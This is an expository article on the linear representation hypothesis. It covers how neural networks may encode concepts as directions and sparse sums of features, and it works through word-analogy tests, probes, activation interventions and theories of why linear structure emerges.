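# The linear representation hypothesis and the sparsity of neural network embeddings

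## What the linear representation hypothesis says

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers, or vector, called the network's representation of the input. The numbers are not labeled, and the network's design does not determine where in the vector it records that a text mentions tennis or has an angry tone, if it records such things at all.

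The linear representation hypothesis, in its loosest form, is that properties of a neural network's input correspond to directions in the space of its embedding vectors. The idea goes back to word embeddings, vectors for single words, in which the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The name is more recent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. It traces the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard.

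Many authors add to the hypothesis the claim that each vector is a sum of only a few directions from a very large set. This claim is separate, and most of the evidence that networks represent concepts as directions neither supports nor undermines it.

### The vocabulary, on an example in three dimensions

As an example, we can imagine a network whose representations have three numbers instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. It computes the representation f = (3, 2, 1) for the headline "Top seed wins tennis final". Researchers call a representation an embedding when it is the network's output and an activation when they read it from an inner layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions tennis".

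A direction is a vector of length 1. The dot product of a vector f with a direction measures how far f points along it, and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For f = (3, 2, 1) and the direction (1, 0, 0), the dot product is 3·1 + 2·0 + 1·0 = 3.

A basis is a set of as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, here three. The axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a basis. Every vector has exactly one expansion in a given basis. The expansion of f on these axes is 3, 2, 1, and another basis would give three other numbers.

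A dictionary is looser. It is any set of directions from which one builds representations as weighted sums. Each direction in it is an atom, and a dictionary with more atoms than the space has dimensions is overcomplete. Suppose the invented network has four features, with these atoms:

- a₁ = (1, 0, 0), "mentions tennis"
- a₂ = (0, 1, 0), "mentions money"
- a₃ = (0, 0, 1), "mentions France"
- a₄ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), "describes a victory"

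The headline's representation is then 1·a₁ + 3·a₄. The list of weights, (1, 0, 0, 3), is its code. But (3, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0.5, 1.5) are also codes for the same vector, as are infinitely many others, so we can't tell from the vector alone which code is right. A code is sparse when it has few non-zero weights relative to the number of dimensions. We call the number of non-zero weights k, so the three codes above have k = 2, 3 and 4.

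An atom's dot product with f can differ from its weight in f. The dot product of f with the tennis atom is 3, while the weight on that atom is 1. The extra 2 comes from the victory atom, a₄, which has a weight of 3 and a dot product of 2/3 with the tennis atom. This surplus is called interference. Using the vector (1, −1, 0) instead of the tennis atom avoids it, giving a dot product of exactly 1, because (1, −1, 0) is perpendicular to a₄. A vector used in this way is called a probe vector, and a probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a feature from representations. However, any headline that mentions money will lower the reading from this probe vector.

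### Four claims under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action (2026)* concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". The question of sparsity requires distinguishing four members of this family.

1. The direction claim: for some concepts there is a direction along which one can read the concept from the representation, or change it.
2. The sum claim: the whole representation is a weighted sum of feature directions, f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M. In matrix form this is f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and z(x) is the code of input x.
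3. The readout claim: a linear function recovers each weight in z(x) from f(x), up to a small error.
4. The sparsity claim: for any one input, nearly all the weights in z(x) are zero.

The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all or nearly all of the features a network uses are represented linearly.

The direction claim concerns one concept at a time and does not explain the rest of the vector, so even a thousand successful probes would not establish the sum claim. In the example, a probe for "sports result" might work well along a direction midway between a₁ and a₄, but adding a "sports result" term to the sum would count the same content twice. The features that probes can detect therefore need not be the same as the terms of a valid sum.

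The sum claim also does not imply linear readout. If all four weights in the example vary freely, no linear function can recover them from three numbers. The formula f(x) = Az(x) also does not specify how many terms are nonzero for a given input. Every vector satisfies it trivially, because any vector is a weighted sum of the coordinate axes. The formula has content only if the weights track properties of the input that one can specify independently, or if few of the weights are nonzero.

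### What the published definitions contain

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states the direction claim most carefully. It distinguishes three senses of "linear". In the subspace sense, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" point the same way. In the measurement sense, a linear function of the representation gives the log-odds that a concept applies, such as that a text is in French rather than English. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the representation of "He is the" shifts the predicted next word from "king" to "queen". The main theoretical result, as Lee and colleagues summarize it, is that a suitable inner product (a rule for computing dot products) unifies these three senses, which are not obviously connected.

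All three senses concern single concepts and don't specify what the rest of the vector consists of. Lee and colleagues point to two further limits. The definition relies on pairs of opposites, but a feature such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" has no natural opposite. The proofs cover only the last layer, just before the model converts its representation into probabilities for the next word, although other authors often cite them to support claims about intermediate layers.

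Elhage and colleagues apply the hypothesis to the whole vector and split it into two properties. Decomposability means that a representation can be described in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, and that several features present together yield the weighted sum of their directions. The features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and only the step from features to vector is linear. Elhage and colleagues expect linearity because of how networks are built. A layer is mostly a linear function followed by a simple non-linearity, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, while a feature stored in some other way would take several layers to extract. They add that a neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces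 linear features, and that representing features as directions may help a network generalize.

Whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" acknowledges this and considers three working definitions without committing to one. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat + car" is as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may use properties nobody has yet understood. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper was written with the third definition in mind, though it admits that this definition is slightly circular.

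A sum of features also doesn't record how the features are related. If the only features are "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball", then a red cube beside a blue ball has the same sum as a blue cube beside a red ball. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks (2024)* calls this the "bag of features" picture and examines whether representations have more structure than that, as the data in most computer programs does. The claim that representations are sums of features can still hold, but only if the dictionary is enlarged with further features, such as "red cube".

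Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, on directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm when they are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were always active, the network kept the two most important, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% absence it stored all five, spread out as a pentagon. If one feature of a regular pentagon is active alone at strength 1, the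 dot products with the five directions are 1 for itself, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the remaining two. A neuron that subtracts a small constant and sets negative results to zero removes all the false signals and keeps most of the true one. Recovery is harder when several features are active at once, but if each of the five appears independently in one input out of ten, an active feature is the only one active about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

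Superposition therefore causes little interference when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues define linearity without reference to sparsity, which they add to the data by hand in their toy experiments.

In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the study, criticized that definition for combining two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear representation" to mean only the second idea, which he defines by two requirements. Composition as addition means that features present together add up. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger instance of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Under this definition, a feature can occupy several dimensions. For example, the days of the week could lie on a closed curve, with "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.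 Each point on the curve would define a ray, along which vectors of every length have the same meaning. A probe for one fixed property, such as "Tuesday", would still find a direction, so a successful probe does not show that the underlying feature is one-dimensional. Olah mentions linear readout as a possible third requirement but is not confident that it belongs in the definition.

That open point is the whole subject of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They call the sum claim linear representation and the readout claim linear accessibility, and remark that earlier work, Elhage and colleagues included, often treats the two as equivalent. In their framework each feature has two vectors. The representation vector aᵢ is what the feature adds to the sum, and the probe vector bᵢ is what recovers its weight. Accessibility requires that the dot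 product of bᵢ with f(x) differ from zᵢ(x) by less than a tolerance ε, for every input in a stated set. Since f(x) is a sum, the reading is

bᵢ · f(x) = z₁(x)(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(x)(bᵢ · a₂) + … + z_M(x)(bᵢ · a_M).

For the reading to be right, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1, and the dot product of each probe vector with every other feature's representation vector must be close to 0. The representation vectors need not be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not perpendicular, though suitable probe vectors can still read both features without error. The tennis and victory atoms above are another example.

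The formula also shows how sparsity, an assumption about the inputs, limits interference. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1 and every unwanted dot product is smaller than ε/k. If at most k features are active, the interference in any reading stays below ε, however many features the dictionary holds. With no limit on the number of active features, the interference could grow without bound as the dictionary grows. Garg and colleagues prove that, under this sparsity assumption, linear readout needs more dimensions than readout by an arbitrary method, so accessibility is the stronger hypothesis.

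*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), by the same three researchers, builds sparsity into the hypothesis itself. It starts from the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of this headline should reveal that the text discusses tennis, names each of the two players, concerns a championship match, is set in England and reports a decisive victory. There are many more such concepts than dimensions, so the matrix A has no inverse, and z(x) is recoverable only if it is sparse and A is well-behaved. The paper therefore postulates that f(x) = Az(x) for every input, that no weight is negative, and that at most K weights are non-zero. "Well-behaved" means that a code with up to 2K non-zero weights never yields a vector much shorter than the code itself. Two different codes with at most K non-zero weights therefore cannot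 give the same vector, because their difference would have at most 2K non-zero weights and yield zero. The four atoms of the invented network fail this test for K = 2, because (2/3)a₁ + (2/3)a₂ and a₄ − (1/3)a₃ are the same vector. The postulate guarantees that the weights can be recovered, but not that a linear method can recover them. The paper derives predictions from the postulate and tests them.

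| Formulation | Direction | Sum | Linear readout | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | yes, in three senses | no | for single concepts | no |
| Elhage and colleagues | yes | yes | named as a benefit | assumed when explaining superposition |
| Olah's note for Anthropic | a feature may need several | yes | possible addition | no |
| Garg and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, as a separate claim | assumed of the inputs |
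| Peng and colleagues | yes | yes | recoverable, perhaps not linearly | yes |

A result in favour of "the linear representation hypothesis" may therefore support anywhere from one to all four columns of this table. Evidence against sparse codes would count against the hypothesis only for the version in the last row.

### Linear without sparsity, and sparsity without meaning

Two invented cases show how far the claims can come apart.

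A representation can be linear without being sparse. For example, a network could represent weather reports in three dimensions, with perpendicular directions for temperature, humidity and air pressure, each measured on a scale that starts at zero. A dot product reads each quantity exactly, adding a multiple of one direction changes only that quantity, and the whole vector is the sum of the three terms, so the direction, sum and readout claims all hold without error. But all three quantities are above zero in every report, so the code never contains a zero. Another finite dictionary wouldn't help. If the three quantities vary independently, the representations fill a solid region of space, while sums of two atoms from a finite dictionary reach only a finite number of planes, so almost every report needs three terms. Using fewer terms requires tolerating some error. With a large enough dictionary,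 some atom points nearly the same way as any given vector, so a claim of sparsity means little unless it includes the reconstruction error.

A program could scramble the characters of a text into two different numbers between 1 and 10,000, look up the directions with those numbers in a fixed list of random directions in 500 dimensions, and add them. The sum claim would hold, and every representation would have a code with k = 2, which is about as sparse as a code can be. Even readout would work tolerably well, because random directions in 500 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and the two atoms in use stand out from the rest. But deleting a comma would change the pair. Two reports of the same tennis match would almost never share an atom, and a probe trained to detect tennis would do no better than guessing on new texts. The atoms represent only the output of the scrambling, yet they count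 as features if any function of the input does, which is a good reason to want a narrower definition.

Less artificial procedures can approach the same result. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary by training to rebuild representations from a sparse code. With enough atoms, it could learn one for each text in its training data. Every code would then have a single non-zero weight, and the dictionary would be a list of the texts.

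### The strong version and Smith's objection

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that atoms represent some or many of the features a network uses, from a strong one, that atoms represent all or the vast majority of them. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity in August 2024. He considers the weak hypothesis well supported but argues that this support doesn't establish the strong one, because finding many features that fit the model does not show that such features are typical.

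Smith also identifies the usually unstated assumption that each atom stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. He calls this monosemanticity, and it is logically independent of linearity. A network might keep a counter for an internal loop along a single direction, and nobody could make sense of that direction by looking at the texts that activate it. The strong hypothesis and monosemanticity together imply that a long enough catalogue of atoms would describe the network completely. Some AI safety proposals rely on this, since they involve listing all the features and checking each one. Smith doubts that longer catalogues bring more understanding. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with spare capacity may learn nine atoms, one for each combination, and miss the six features that the network combines.

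He takes his deepest argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can know something tacitly, by being disposed to act correctly, without representing that knowledge internally. A chess player may well have a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on that picture is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. At some point, the player must be able to choose a move without consulting a further picture. Similarly, a network could handle knights correctly through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no feature that represents how knights move.

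If that is right, a complete catalogue of atoms would still omit some of the knowledge in a network. The sum claim could still be true, because it is about representations, and tacit knowledge of this sort would be in the network's weights. Every representation could be an exact and even sparse sum of feature directions while the knight's move appears in none of them. The objection counts against the strong version as an account of how a network works, but much less as an account of what its vectors contain.

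One reader who commented on the essay doubted that present methods could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function in the computation that could not be broken down into directions would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and he cited work on features that need more than one dimension. He conceded that a defender could always rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely. Another reader suggested that the non-linear layers of ordinary language models were already such structures. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but said that *Toy Models of Superposition* treats those layers as approximate operations on directions and the remainder as noise. A third reader partly defended the hypothesis, arguing that a layer that has to both combine several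 things and decide something about them should use a single direction, perpendicular to the decision boundary, while things combined without any decision could spread over more dimensions. Smith later thought he had been too cautious, and that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples that can refute the strong hypothesis, but they observe that hardly anything can refute the weak one, which says only that *some* features have directions. Finding a direction for one feature in one model does not establish that other features have directions, or that the result will hold in the model's successor. They would therefore require researchers to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data whenever they claim linearity.

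In the same discussion, Smith described one testable consequence of the stronger versions. If there is a true set of atoms, sufficiently large and well-tuned SAEs should converge on it. He knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues make predictions of this kind. Their predictions depend on the sparsity claim, because a sum with no limit on the number of terms would not determine a unique set of atoms.

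## Evidence that directions carry meaning

Researchers have tested whether directions carry meaning by subtracting one word vector from another, training probes, and altering a network's activations while it runs. They tried subtraction first and argued about it longest.

### Word analogies

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors in the input layer of neural language models. They found that each relationship between words had a characteristic offset, the difference between two word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". Using these offsets, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions.

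In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the networks now known as word2vec, which learn word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours in a text. They also wrote a larger test, with 19,544 questions in 14 categories. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", one computes

x = v(biggest) − v(big) + v(small)

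and looks for the word whose vector has the largest cosine with x, the cosine being the dot product after both vectors have been scaled to length 1. The search skips the three words in the question. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym is a mistake. With 640-dimensional vectors and the same training data for every model, one version of word2vec answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, against 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network. The vocabulary had 82,000 words, so blind guessing would score close to zero.

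Results on the analogy test depend on excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without this exclusion. For questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", the nearest vector belonged to the third word, "scream", in 93% of cases and to the second word in another 5%. Linzen also tested a baseline that ignores the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of the third word. It got 70% of the plurals right, because "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the offset. Even moving in the opposite direction from the offset got 45% of them right. If the offset determined the answers, reversing the questions should not affect accuracy, but accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53%.

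Nearness explained only part of the offset method's success, though. The method beat the baselines in every category, and in one set of vectors it averaged 60%, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour alone.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accepted the criticism of the test and asked whether the regularity survives a better one. Suppose the question is "France is to Paris as China is to what?". Write b for China, b* for Beijing, o₁ for Paris − France and o₂ for Beijing − China. Leaving lengths aside, the score of the right answer is

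(b + o₁) · b* = b · b* + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · b.

The first term measures how near Beijing is to China. The second measures whether the two offsets are parallel, the property the test is supposed to detect. The third is the same for every candidate answer. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues examined, the first term was the largest.

The same algebra shows why the test fails when the question words can be answers. For vectors of length 1, Beijing scores higher than China only if o₁ · o₂ is greater than 1 − b · b*, which is half the squared length of o₂. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore exceed 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60°. For grammatical endings such as plurals, Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.295, or about 73°. This cosine is too low to pass the test, but well above the average of 0.000 for offsets between randomly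 drawn words.

Two offsets can have a positive cosine even when the words are paired incorrectly. If countries cluster in one part of the space and capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared true pairs with shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They applied it to 40 relations of 50 word pairs each.

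| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (such as plurals) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (such as added prefixes) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (such as capitals) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (such as antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

So word2vec encodes grammatical relations as directions. For encyclopedic relations, most of the apparent parallelism comes from the clustering of countries and capitals, and the true pairs are only slightly more parallel than shuffled ones. Pairs from deliberately mismatched categories even had a higher average cosine, 0.260, than the true encyclopedic pairs. The famous examples in this literature come disproportionately from the relations with the weakest evidence.

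Offsets also pick up differences that have nothing to do with the relation. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for analogy parallelograms among the atoms that SAEs learned from language models. The parallelograms became much cleaner after the researchers removed directions for distractors such as word length.

### Probes, and what they can learn by themselves

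A probe can be trained on labeled examples, without the matched word pairs that subtraction requires, and it works on the inner layers of a network. Probing goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who, according to Garg and colleagues, found that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat more easily from deeper layers of vision networks.

The best-known case concerns the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, with no picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal next moves almost without error. The researchers then trained probes to recover the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on fewer than 2% when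 applied to the model's best layer. The model therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg overturned the second conclusion in 2023 by relabeling each piece as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes did about as well as the nonlinear ones had.

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe for "black" can fail even when the network stores both whose piece it is and whose turn it is along directions. Let m be +1 for a piece that belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's piece ("yours"), and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The piece is black when m·t = +1 and white when m·t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t, with or without a constant, has the same sign as m·t in all four cases. The nonlinear probe succeeded because it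 could compute the product.

A linear probe may fail because its labels are poorly chosen, so a failure doesn't refute linearity. But a researcher who is free to keep changing the labels can always rescue the hypothesis, as Smith conceded of loose definitions of "feature". The Othello result withstands this objection because the new labels had a reason behind them (the model predicts moves for both players in turn) and because Nanda and colleagues could use the direction to control the model. When they pushed an activation along the probe's direction to turn a "mine" into a "yours", the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

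A common objection to probes is that a trained classifier may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the representation. John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Tennis" might be category 12 and "money" category 31. The language model cannot have represented these categories, because the researchers invented them after it was trained. A probe can still learn them by memorizing each word's label, and can then label the same words in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task with random labels.

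On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both assigned the right part of speech to about 97% of words. On random labels, the probe with the hidden layer still scored about 93%, while the linear probe scored about 71%. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much stronger evidence about what the representation encodes, because that probe was less able to learn arbitrary labels.

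Even so, 71% is high for meaningless labels, and the reason is geometrical. In n dimensions, a linear classifier with a constant term can divide n + 1 points into two classes in any way, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). So in 1,000 dimensions there is a direction for each of the 2¹⁰⁰¹ ways to divide 1,001 words into two classes. A direction that separates some examples is therefore evidence of meaning only if it also works on examples the probe could not have memorized, which means unseen words for part of speech and unseen games for the Othello board.

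A selective probe that generalizes shows that the information is in the representation and easy to extract. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses that information.

### Changing a direction and watching the output

A feature's probe vector, which a probe tests, can differ from its representation vector, which an intervention uses. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements worked about as well as other probes, and had more effect on the model's output when used to intervene.

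The two main kinds of intervention are steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and ablation, which removes the component along a direction u by replacing f with f − (f · u)u. In the earlier tennis headline example, f = (3, 2, 1), and ablating the tennis atom (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 1). But 2 of the 3 units removed were interference from the victory atom. Ablating one feature can therefore damage another that overlaps with it, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show which feature the model was using.

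In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a direction with positive texts at one end and negative texts at the other. Several methods, from comparing averages to training probes, gave similar directions. When they ablated the direction in a language model that was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that was right 90% of the time on a two-way choice would fall to about 60%. Ablating the direction only at the commas removed 36% of the above-chance accuracy, which suggests that the model uses punctuation marks to store a summary of the preceding clause. A probe would not have revealed this, because it shows where information is present but not where the model uses it.

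Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised the most serious objection to this kind of evidence in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). It concerns patching, in which a researcher replaces the component of an activation along some direction with the component from another input. If the output changes accordingly, the researcher concludes that the model stores the feature along that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

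A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer reads it. Suppose the second is a dormant pathway, meaning that it is always 0 on real texts but later layers would respond if it changed. A positive text then has the activation (1, 0) and a negative text (−1, 0). Along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2, the positive text's component is 1/√2 and the negative text's is −1/√2. Patching the negative text's component into the positive text turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Later layers respond to the change in the second coordinate, and the output changes as if the model had read a negative text, even though the model doesn't use the first coordinate and never activates the second on real texts.

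The example also suggests two checks that would catch the error. The first is to patch the whole activation, which turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and has no effect on the output. It is suspicious if patching one direction has more effect than that. The second is to patch only the part of u that later layers can read, (0, 1), which also does nothing because both texts have a 0 there. The risk is greatest when one finds the direction by searching for whatever changes the output most. By contrast, the difference between the averages for positive and negative texts is (2, 0), which has no dormant part. The sentiment result is therefore better protected than most against this error, since one of the methods that found the direction used only averages.

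In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed the word "illusion". They argued that such effects are a normal consequence of how networks distribute information and can arise even when the patched direction is a reasonable account of what the model does. The disagreement is partly about what "using" a direction means. The two-dimensional example is clear because we stipulated that nothing reads the first coordinate, but in a real network almost every direction has some small effect on something downstream. Asking for the two checks would be fair in either case.

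In *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, asking for a concept in the prompt steered the output better than any method that added a direction. A direction can therefore affect a model's behaviour without being the most effective way to control it. Other interventions swap the direction of one vocabulary word for that of another, and these have their own controls.

### Why training produces parallel differences

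Nobody designed word2vec or language models to make vector differences parallel. Two lines of theory explain why it happens, one starting from the output layer and the other from the statistics of text.

A language model ends with a log-linear layer. It has a vector g(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, called an unembedding vector, and it computes the probability of y after the context x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of the same expression over all words).

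Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the ratio of two such probabilities. The denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

ln [p(king|x) / p(queen|x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

Take a context that leaves the sex of the next person open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose that in every context of this sort the odds of male against female are the same, say 2 to 1, whether the choice is between "king" and "queen" or between "man" and "woman". Then f(x) has the same dot product, ln 2 or about 0.69, with both differences. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

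f(x) · [(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))] = 0

for all these contexts. The two differences can disagree only in directions perpendicular to every such f(x). Within the space that these contexts span, they are identical, and so parallel.

The assumption of constant odds holds exactly if concepts are statistically independent, which they are not in real text. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. Some contexts, such as "She ruled the country as its", determine whether the next word is male or female. The correct odds of "king" against "queen" are then zero, and the formula can give zero only if the dot product becomes infinite. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, can never reach infinity, so it keeps lengthening the difference vector. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the *direction* of such a vector nevertheless converges to the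 one that separates the two kinds of context (male and female) by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the difference between "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between "man" and "woman".

The proof holds the context representations fixed and simplifies the loss, whereas real training changes both sets of vectors at once. However, linear directions still emerged in simulations where Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies between concepts at random. Some of the theory's predictions also held in the language model LLaMA-2. The argument does not depend on the architecture beneath the output layer.

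The second line of theory does not require a neural network. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1. With the two attributes "royal" and "female", king is (+1, −1), queen (+1, +1), man (−1, −1) and woman (−1, +1). They assume that each attribute independently affects how often two words occur near each other. Suppose that agreeing on an attribute makes two words 1.5 times as likely to co-occur as they would by chance, and disagreeing makes them half as likely. Then "king" occurs near "woman" at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times the chance rate, and "queen" at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times. "Man" occurs near "woman" at 0.75 times the chance rate, and "woman" occurs near itself at 2.25 times. Both ratios are 1 to 3, because changing the attribute "female" multiplies the rate by the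 same factor, whatever the word's other attributes.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. For words i and j with attribute lists αᵢ and αⱼ, the logarithm of the co-occurrence rate becomes

δ + η · αᵢ + η · αⱼ + γ₁αᵢ₁αⱼ₁ + … + γ_dαᵢ_dαⱼ_d,

where δ, the list η and the γ's are constants. A table of such numbers has rank at most d + 1, meaning that d + 1 dimensions suffice to reproduce it. Word2vec approximately factorizes a table of this kind, so that dot products between word vectors match its entries. The resulting vector for word i is W(i) = c + Bαᵢ, with a constant vector c and a constant matrix B. The analogy follows at once:

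W(king) − W(man) + W(woman) = c + B(α_king − α_man + α_woman) = c + Bα_queen = W(queen).

Analogies hold exactly, whatever the strength of the attributes, when one factorizes the logarithms of the co-occurrence rates. If one factorizes the raw rates instead, analogies hold only approximately and break down as one adds dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues found the same contrast in Wikipedia text, where vectors built from logarithms always did better on the 2013 analogy test. In simulations, the analogies also survived noise in the table and the removal of 85% of the possible words. This fits an older observation that had seemed odd: analogies persist even when one deletes every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart from the corpus, because the evidence for the offset is spread over all the other words.

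This works only if the attributes are discrete. When an attribute varies continuously, as the season does over the year, the same approach predicts circles and other curves.

If co-occurrence drives linearity, then how often words appear in a model's training data should matter. Jack Merullo, Noah Smith and colleagues tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), using models whose training data can be inspected. For factual relations, such as that between a country and its capital, they measured how well a single linear function could turn the representation of the subject (the country) into that of the object (the capital). A good linear function appeared consistently once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the training data of OLMo-7B, and about 2,000 times in that of GPT-J, regardless of when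 in training this happened. The quality of the linear function in a finished model could also be used to predict how often its training data mentioned a term. "Linear" has a wider meaning here than in the analogies, because a linear function may rotate and stretch a vector as well as shift it.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) report a related pattern in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Language models and text-embedding models agree more closely about how frequent words relate to one another, and their disagreement shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of word frequency, as sampling error would. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the theory. They also imply that most of the published evidence is likely to overstate how well the hypothesis holds, because it comes from common words and well-known facts.

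### Hierarchies, and the geometry of random vectors

The theories above concern pairs of opposites. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the geometry to concepts without an opposite, such as "animal". Their theory predicts that the difference between the vectors for a specific concept and a more general one is perpendicular to the vector for the general one. For example, the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". The theory also predicts that the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, the generalization of a triangle or a pyramid to more dimensions. Park and colleagues tested the theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3, and their results matched the predictions.

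Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the published code on concepts for which the result should fail. They made up five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. These categories showed the same right angles and polytopes. Emotions did too, with "joy" perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. When they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones, the pattern remained. They concluded that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

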